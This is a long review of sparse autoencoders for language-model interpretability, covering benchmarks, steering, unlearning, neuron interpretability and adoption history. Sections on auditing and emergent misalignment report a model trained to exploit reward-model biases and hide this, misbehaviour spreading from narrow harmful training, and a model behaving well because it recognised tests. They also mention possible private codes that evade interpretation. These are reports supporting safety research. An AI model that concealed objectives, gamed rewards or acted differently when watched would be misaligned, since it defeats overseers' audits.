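The method detects the concept by computing the dot product x·w for an activation x. It steers by replacing x with x + αw, where α sets the strength.

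For detection, difference-in-means and linear probes both had an average AUC of 0.94, while SAE latents scored 0.70. Most of this gap arose because the automated descriptions used to choose latents were poor at identifying the right one. When the team instead used the labelled texts to find the latent that best separated the two classes, the SAE's AUC rose to 0.92. But a classifier that merely counted words scored 0.91, so 0.92 is not impressive on these texts.

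To test steering, the team gave the models ordinary instructions and asked a language model to rate each response from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it expressed the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. This penalises steering so strong that the model constantly mentions the concept and stops following the instruction. For each concept, the team tried 14 strengths, picked the one that scored best on half of the instructions and measured its score on the other half.

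Prompting, which here meant adding a written instruction to include the concept, had the best average score, 0.89. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights, scored 0.62. Difference-in-means scored 0.24 and the SAE 0.17. Linear probes were among the best detectors but scored only 0.10, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept is not necessarily good for producing it. The latents the team had selected from labelled texts were no better for steering than those with matching descriptions.

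SAEs performed much worse than prompting and fine-tuning but were closer to other methods that add a single direction. Difference-in-means outperformed them on about 60 percent of concepts. The best single-direction method, Wu and colleagues' own ReFT-r1, scored 0.54. It learns one direction from labelled texts and uses it for both detection and steering. The team acknowledges that the SAE's results partly reflect the Neuronpedia descriptions, which often concern particular tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

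### Choosing latents by their effects

A description based on the text that activates a latent may reveal little about what happens when someone turns the latent up. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose testing this directly. They first find the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. They then turn the latent up while the model processes the neutral words "In my experience," and check whether it now predicts one of those tokens. For the highest-ranked of the 20, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

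P = (1 − r/V) × p

The latent's output score is P after the change minus P before it.

One latent that fires on the word "primary" has an output score close to zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A latent whose direction promotes the word "hair" has an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to continue "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High output scores were most common in later layers, and latents that reliably responded to a word rarely also made the model produce it.

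Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, discarding latents with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues tested it | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues tested it, all latents | 0.29 | 0.39 |
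| The same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The improvement is large, and at layer 31 the selected latents beat every other method that adds a single direction. But selection explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31, the SAE scored 0.39 without selection, so most of the gain there came from other differences between the two set-ups. The selected scores also seem to cover only the concepts whose latents passed the test, while the other methods steered all 500. In a random sample of latents, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60 percent, so someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that its latent failed the test.

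In the newest reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with post tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, instead of using the Neuronpedia descriptions. They treated each latent as a detector for each tag, kept only the best matches, and steered Gemma-2-9B with them. On several of the 11 forums they tried, the SAE's score was about the same as the one AxBench reported for LoRA, but still below prompting.

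The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's own concepts, so the two results are not directly comparable. Stack Exchange tags are probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen had also selected the concepts that the SAE matched best. Their stronger evidence is the rating for how well the output expresses the concept, taken alone. Steering scored well below prompting on this rating with Neuronpedia descriptions, but the new labels closed most of the gap. The gap stayed mostly closed even when they stopped using the output score to select latents, so a latent that accurately detects a tag's topic could often produce it too. AxBench had found no such benefit from choosing latents by detection.

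Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal. They think prompting will be hard to match because developers train chat models to follow prompts, and they describe steering as controlled damage to the model. Other researchers are still improving the choice of latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best method across several tasks. It also finds that other latents pointing in similar directions to a linear probe often steer about as well.

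These results show that AxBench understated what SAEs can do. They also weaken one of the original reasons for using SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen needed a large labelled dataset to find which latents to use.

### Removing knowledge

In the earliest of these comparisons, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. This work later became SAEBench's unlearning metric. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model.

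The team set latents to negative values because setting them to zero had no noticeable effect. They compared this method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on hazardous texts while preserving them on others. On Gemma-2-2B, the two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less damage to the prediction of ordinary web text.

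The team also replaced the decoder directions of the chosen latents with those of random latents. This made unlearning much less effective on Gemma-2-2B, but on the older model unlearning worked just as well. In that model, the SAE may have done little more than detect biology, and any large disturbance may then have been enough to produce the effect. The SAE method also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still there. RMU may have a similar limitation, since later researchers recovered much of the knowledge it had suppressed.

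Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the techniques for editing them would have to improve before the method could compete with fine-tuning. Their trial was small, and work on the problem continues in papers such as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026). Some reports of SAEs removing concepts from image generators are more encouraging.

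### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Defenders of SAEs often point out that SAEs learn without labels, whereas all these tasks come with labels that a simpler method can use. This explains why linear probes have an advantage, but it doesn't make SAEs more useful on these tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probes the same labels as the baselines, and SAEs did not help even when labels were very scarce. Where labels don't exist, a language model can often write suitable examples for less than a cent per concept, as it did for AxBench.

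Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a better version of the defence in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that the negative results all concern known concepts and that SAEs are especially good at finding unknown ones. In probing, steering and unlearning, a person names the concept first and then acts on it. In other work, the goal is to find the concept. For instance, a political scientist who wants to know which topics distinguish the speeches of two parties can't train a probe for a topic that nobody has thought of.

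Peng and colleagues' main example is work by Movva and others on what makes people click on news headlines. The method trains an SAE on vectors that summarise whole texts, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. They report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

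Unreliable latents do less harm in this kind of work than in monitoring. Once a latent suggests a concept, a researcher can label the headlines for that concept and test the hypothesis without the SAE. If the latent fails to fire on some relevant headlines, because of absorption for example, the test will still include them.

Debugging datasets is another use of this kind, and the teams that reported negative results tried it. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before running their main experiment, which presumably helped the linear probe too. The comparison therefore doesn't count the probe's improvement as a benefit of the SAE.

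Kantamneni and colleagues examined a well-known dataset of sentences that people had labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled grammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the team noticed from the best latents that ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop.

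The team then showed that logistic regression could expose both problems. For the second, they ran their classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. So the SAE was not necessary, but it made the problems much easier to see, partly because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its latents. The two lead researchers also doubt that this alternative would work if the flaw were only the second or third most important pattern. A linear probe gives one direction, while an SAE can list several patterns.

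The evidence that SAEs help discover unknown concepts is promising, but there is less of it than there is evidence against SAEs on known concepts. None of these studies timed researchers with and without an SAE on the same search, although Kantamneni and Engels suggest that such a test might favour SAEs. Movva is one of the two lead researchers on both the headline study and the paper that cites it as evidence. The distinction between known and unknown concepts is also less clear than it looks, as Peng and colleagues partly acknowledge. In one earlier study, SAEs did better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code, even though the concept was known in advance.

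### What losing to a baseline implies

A poor result on a practical task is weak evidence about whether latents match the model's features. The reader who objected to the use of one layer also argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse than simpler methods. For example, Gemma may not have a feature for whether one sentence follows from another. A linear probe could still do fairly well by combining hundreds of loosely related features, while a probe limited to 16 true features could not. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a model's true features might help probes only a little.

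Smith and colleagues accept that no single failure proves much, since the task may have suited SAEs badly. They are more concerned by the shortage of successes, and argue that if SAEs were a large step forward, researchers would have more easily found convincing tasks on which they beat the alternatives. This reasoning contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. It is a persuasive argument against expecting SAEs to improve every part of interpretability, but it is less persuasive for exploratory work, where researchers have run far fewer controlled comparisons.

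As of 2026, how well SAEs compare with simpler methods depends on whether the user can name the concept in advance. Linear probes take less compute and are usually better at detecting a known concept. Prompting is still the best way to make a model produce one, although well-chosen SAE latents now compete with other methods that add a single direction to the model's activations. The case for SAEs is strongest when researchers are searching for patterns that nobody has named, provided that they then test those patterns by other means.

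## What laboratories have learned by using sparse autoencoders

Defenders of SAEs often point to case reports, in which researchers at AI companies used SAEs to investigate a particular model and learned something. These investigations study larger models than most benchmarks do and address questions the researchers wanted answered. But researchers tend to publish the investigations that went well, and they don't always check whether a simpler method would have given the same answer.

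### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes the best-known case, a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Companies train chat models partly with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as a human rater would. The researchers gave a version of Claude a hidden objective, to do whatever it had learned would score well with reward models. Four teams who had not been told about the objective then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model.

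Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reused the altered model and described its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first read synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

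Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and analysis of the training data. SAEs helped the auditors find relevant training documents. If a latent fires while the model answers an ordinary question, an auditor can search for training documents that activate the same latent, and in this case those documents revealed the objective.

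The game was not a controlled test of SAEs. The losing team had neither an SAE nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show that SAEs were necessary. Anthropic had also built the problem around a distinctive set of documents, which suits a method that finds text by topic.

A later Anthropic study, also led by Trenton Bricken, replaced the human teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded when their SAE had been trained on the same data as the altered model, and failed when the SAE's training text left out the synthetic documents. They suggest that an SAE may serve here as a complicated form of "semantic search" for incriminating text.

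Their own experiment supports this suspicion. They gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools, including an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any combination. It revealed latents for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that linked them.

Ordinary search did well when the agents looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the synthetic documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they seemed to assume that the problem was there. A company auditing its own model can search the training data directly, so the SAE's advantage would have to come from problems that an auditor wouldn't think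 to search for.

### Latents linked to emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to look for the cause in GPT-4o.

The researchers ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after the harmful training and ranked the SAE's latents by how much their activation increased. They then steered the model with the highest-ranked latents to see which ones affected its behaviour. The most influential latent activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down improved the behaviour of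 the harmfully trained versions.

This is better evidence for SAEs than the auditing game, because nobody had planted the answer and the researchers did not have to name the concept before they found it. The texts that activated the latent suggested that the harmful training had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned in pretraining, and the researchers could test this explanation by steering.

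A simpler method can provide similar control. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-means to compute a direction from a smaller open model's misaligned and well-behaved answers. Removing that direction greatly reduced the misbehaviour, even in versions of the model trained on other harmful data. The two teams studied different models, so their results don't show which method controls behaviour better. But difference-in-means requires examples of the misbehaviour and doesn't describe the direction it produces. The SAE's particular contribution was to link the misbehaviour to fictional villains and similar characters.

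### Audits before release

Anthropic also uses SAE latents in the safety investigations it reports in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, its researchers compared latents at different stages of training. Latents related to fake or suspicious scenarios had grown stronger, and suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often in certain tests. This suggested that the model behaved well in those tests partly because it represented them as tests.

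Finding those latents was a discovery, but there are simpler ways to steer a model. For the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers computed steering vectors without an SAE. They took the activations on a prompt in which the model is told it is being tested and subtracted the activations on a matched control prompt.

The same audit gives a more specific example of what SAEs can add. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that it had computed the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that result.

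They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributes to a particular output. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. A latent for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output, but it had less influence on the final answer. A linear probe might also have detected the early answer, but it would not have measured how much each result influenced the final one.

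Anthropic's auditors had noticed this behaviour in automated tests, so they did not choose it to suit SAEs. But a single example does not show how often an SAE helps when auditors try one.

### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to produce attribution graphs. An ordinary SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes the activations at the next point from them. To study that computation, researchers train a transcoder, which is built like an SAE but predicts a feedforward network's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

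To trace a prompt, the researchers substitute the transcoder for the feedforward networks and add its errors back as separate terms, so that the combined system gives exactly the original output. They also hold the model's attention patterns fixed. The direct influence of one latent on another is then a simple product:

contribution of latent i to latent j = strength of i × weight of the connection from i to j

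For example, if a latent has a strength of 2 and connects to another latent with a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the second latent's input. An attribution graph shows the largest of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from latents for Dallas through latents for Texas to the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas latents with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

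"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even in those examples, the researchers believe they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The success rate is useful because few case reports include one, but it is a generous estimate of how often the method explains a model's behaviour, since the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying.

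A different method supports at least one of the findings. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku 3.5 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it represented the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar signs of planning in Opus 4.6 without using an SAE or transcoder. When they altered the activation at the line break to represent a mouse instead of a rabbit, the model switched to "mouse" or "house" in about half of their attempts.

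Circuit tracing may not need transcoders either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the neurons in a model's feedforward networks give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs, and they built a system that traces circuits directly through the neurons. Because neurons are part of the model, a circuit made of them needs no substitute network and has no reconstruction gap. A researcher still has to work out what each neuron does, so a sparse circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand.

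### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic use now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives SAE research less priority than it once did, but still trains SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted on 1 December 2025, describes the team's shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to what the team calls pragmatic interpretability, which means trying to solve safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. Later that month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Outside researchers can use these without paying to train their own.

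Anthropic's newest method replaces the list of latents with ordinary prose. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser, V, receives an activation vector x and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces

loss = ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

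which is the reconstruction error of an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this start the verbaliser produces nonsense. At that stage, the NLA explains about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

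As with SAEs, a description can be wrong even when the reconstruction is good. The two copies could develop a private code that reads like ordinary English but means something else. The researchers tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the plain meaning of the text.

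The descriptions still contain many false statements. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026), the descriptions are right about general topics about 64 percent of the time, but right about specific details, such as quotations and numbers, only 24 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them with other methods.

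Researchers investigated why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples in the training data.

### How the new method did in the auditing game

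The NLA did better than the SAE when AI agents played the auditing game without access to the altered model's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its odd habits, ran the NLA on the response and found a description of the habit as a known reward-model bias.

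This compares NLAs directly with SAEs on a task that Anthropic had earlier used as evidence for SAEs, and both tools were trained on generic text at the same layer. But the agents with an NLA still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts, and the conditions were favourable because the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer described some of the model's habits but not the motive that connected them. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would not have had that earlier work to help choose the layer.

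The NLA also began as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on the synthetic documents. This may explain how its descriptions could name the Oxford study when the NLA's own training text never mentioned it. A company could also start an NLA from a suspect model, so this is an advantage of the method rather than a flaw in the test. However, NLAs did not significantly increase the number of separate habits the agents found. They raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data, but did not help agents that could search only the pretraining text, where ordinary search already worked well. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously.

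SAEs keep some advantages over NLAs. An NLA has to generate hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript, let alone to monitor a model throughout training. An SAE needs only a few simple calculations. An NLA can also add its own inferences, so its description may include things that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE latents as one check on this and found that they generally supported the NLA's descriptions, although the descriptions were often more specific. The two methods could share an error, but agreement between them is more reassuring than a result from either one alone.

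### The argument that neurons are already interpretable

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to understand. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons in modern models have one main job, so researchers can study a network without first training a second one to untangle it. Cammarata had helped create the opposite impression when he co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as an example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron.

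His main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He warns that the figures depend on the cutoff below which he ignores an activation and on what counts as a single job.

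Much of Cammarata's method is re-examining neurons that seemed incoherent, using better tools and records of how they changed during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The texts that activate it would seem unrelated in a list, but its training history explains the connection. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation, which, unlike superposition, groups related concepts.

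He also returned to InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, and now describes that neuron as a detector of V shapes, which include a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. This explanation makes predictions about other images, so it avoids a risk of explanations invented after the fact, which can be broad enough to fit anything. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

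Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, not unrelated ones. If superposition were the main reason neurons are hard to interpret, the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated concepts. This is the strongest part of his case, though it concerns an image model far smaller than current language models.

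### The technical evidence

Goodfire published more systematic measurements on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small feedforward networks. They set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations to zero in the networks that processed each token, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They then traced what activated each neuron and what its output affected, and grouped its uses by function. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered much more than the others.

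AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge given a description predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the task fairly easy. In a harder test, similar to one Gao and colleagues had used on SAE latents, the team replaced a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by removing the originals.

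Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic. Their claims are about neurons inside feedforward networks, but researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, where the individual entries are not neurons in this sense. Those entries did worse than SAE latents in SAEBench's probing tests. Even if Goodfire is right, a researcher who wants to read the residual stream still needs a way to find meaningful directions in it.

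### Objections and replies

People outside the field were enthusiastic about the essay, but researchers within it were less so. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

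Nanda also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time can fully explain a model. In an example reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This objection applies equally to SAE latents. It matters most for safety, where an auditor wants to rule out harmful plans, not just check that most of the model's parts look harmless.

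Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI judged only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is important but overstated in places, points out that this figure is not directly comparable with the later 90 percent. The earlier figure came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. When Cammarata re-examined that model with modern tools, he judged that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the larger uncertainty is how he decides what counts as one meaning.

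testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, praises Goodfire's work but recalls that researchers originally wanted interpretability to help them anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's firing on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations, as an SAE latent can when another latent has absorbed part of its concept.

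More favourable evidence came from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompt, those about a password-cracking tool and those about who wrote a Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. This partly supports Nanda's point that the combinations matter.

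The sparsity result may become less helpful as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of non-mixture models.

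Many of those neurons may be easy to describe individually, but a person can't read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token. Cammarata expects AI agents to do much of that work, and thinks each neuron they explain will make its neighbours easier to explain. The group that studied 23 models says it will next test his 90 percent figure by labelling neurons itself.

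## How adoption and validation compare in time

Most of the tests described so far appeared after many researchers had adopted SAEs. Whether that was too early depends partly on what anyone had tested by then and what critics were telling them.

### How the method spread

The idea is older than the papers that made it popular. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention a 2018 precedent in which researchers built sparse, interpretable representations of sentences. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on using SAEs to separate features in superposition on 13 December 2022, according to *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong. Sharkey also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' September 2023 paper.

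Adoption sped up after Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* at the start of October 2023. Neel Nanda posted an open-source replication on 23 October. By early 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The website Neuronpedia launched on 25 March, and a tool for displaying latents followed six days later.

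The largest SAEs appeared that summer. Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and OpenAI published its 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 in June. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which gave outside researchers free SAEs for models they could also download. All three companies had therefore invested heavily in SAEs within ten months of *Towards Monosemanticity*.

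Some of the field's leaders thought it was making progress on its central problem. In July 2024, Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. His note, "The Next Five Hurdles", appeared in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research reports.

The number of papers is harder to establish, because it depends on what counts as an SAE paper. For their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues found 194 unique records and kept 138 studies, most of them from 2024 to 2026. The survey covers SAEs for analysing language models and building language systems, with some related work on speech and images, so the whole literature must be larger. A substantial literature therefore grew up within about three years. Measuring how fast SAE research grew relative to research on other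 methods would also require a count of all interpretability papers over the same period.

### When the tests arrived

The table sets the main steps in adoption beside tests of the method, and counts months from October 2023.

| Date | Months | Adoption | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0 | *Towards Monosemanticity* and Nanda's replication | Bricken and colleagues' own comparisons |
| March 2024 | 5 | Neuronpedia | Gurnee's report on SAE errors |
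| May–June 2024 | 7–8 | SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 | |
| August 2024 | 10 | Gemma Scope | Anthropic's comparison of how interpretable different designs are |
| December 2024 | 14 | | Beta version of SAEBench |
| January 2025 | 15 | | Paulo and Belrose's test with different seeds |
| February 2025 | 16 | | Kantamneni and colleagues' probes on 113 datasets |
| March 2025 | 17 | Anthropic's auditing game | Revised version of SAEBench |
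| December 2025 | 26 | Gemma Scope 2 | |
| February 2026 | 28 | | Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs |
| May 2026 | 31 | | Chanin's audit of SAEBench |

The companies built very large SAEs before a standard benchmark for them existed, and about 20 months before anyone systematically checked whether partly random SAEs would score as well. But these lags end at the first large study of each kind, and most of those studies had smaller predecessors.

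Bricken and colleagues had already compared dictionaries from two models with different seeds, scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which, and applied automated interpretability to a random model. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues tested SAEs with random decoder directions on one sentence-completion task, before the broader random controls of 2026. The same year, Huang and colleagues introduced RAVEL, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tested SAEs on board games, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues measured absorption. By the end of 2024, this work had shown that SAEs missed much of a chess position and that a latent that seemed to represent a concept could fail to activate on obvious examples of it.

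The gap between adoption and validation also depends on the starting point. The revised SAEBench came 27 months after Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's interim report, 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity* and 7 months after Gemma Scope.

For some tests, the release of Gemma Scope is a reasonable date from which to measure the delay. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues needed many SAEs of different widths and sparsities to study absorption, and Kantamneni and colleagues needed good SAEs for a model large enough to handle varied tasks. Few academic groups could have trained these SAEs themselves. Likewise, Chanin could not have audited SAEBench before it existed, and the revised benchmark was not available for the first 17 of the 31 months before his audit.

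This excuse does not work for every test. A researcher can measure seed dependence just by training the same SAE twice with different seeds, and Paulo and Belrose did much of their work on a model with 160 million parameters. A researcher can build a random control by freezing part of an SAE during training. Karvonen estimated that six small SAEs cost about a dollar to train, so money was probably not the main obstacle to either experiment. The 28 months before the systematic random controls are therefore the hardest lag to explain by a lack of resources.

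### What the chronology leaves open

Publication dates show that researchers adopted SAEs before the method had been thoroughly validated, and that some had tested it before 2025. The dates are a much weaker guide to what researchers knew privately, since a team may find a weakness months before it publishes anything.

The same people often both adopted and tested SAEs. Nanda and Arthur Conmy helped develop Gated SAEs and also co-wrote SAEBench. Nanda also co-wrote the Kantamneni et al. paper, as did Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a lead author of the Gated SAE paper. Their experience with the method probably helped them build better tests. Some adoption was necessary for validation, because researchers could not measure the faults of SAEs until someone had built them.

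Showing that SAE researchers were unusually slow would also require measuring the same lags for other methods. In April 2024, Anthropic described mechanistic interpretability as a small field that was growing quite quickly, and a small field may need a year or more to build a benchmark for any new method. A more direct way to judge the early enthusiasm is to look at the objections available to researchers at the time.

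### Casper's predictions

Some researchers had doubts within weeks of *Towards Monosemanticity*. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue posted on 1 December 2023, one participant called current work "very far from being useful" and objected that it explained little of models' performance, but found the new dictionary learning results encouraging.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, made more specific predictions. On 5 May 2024, he listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. On the day that paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, appeared, he checked the list against it in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024).

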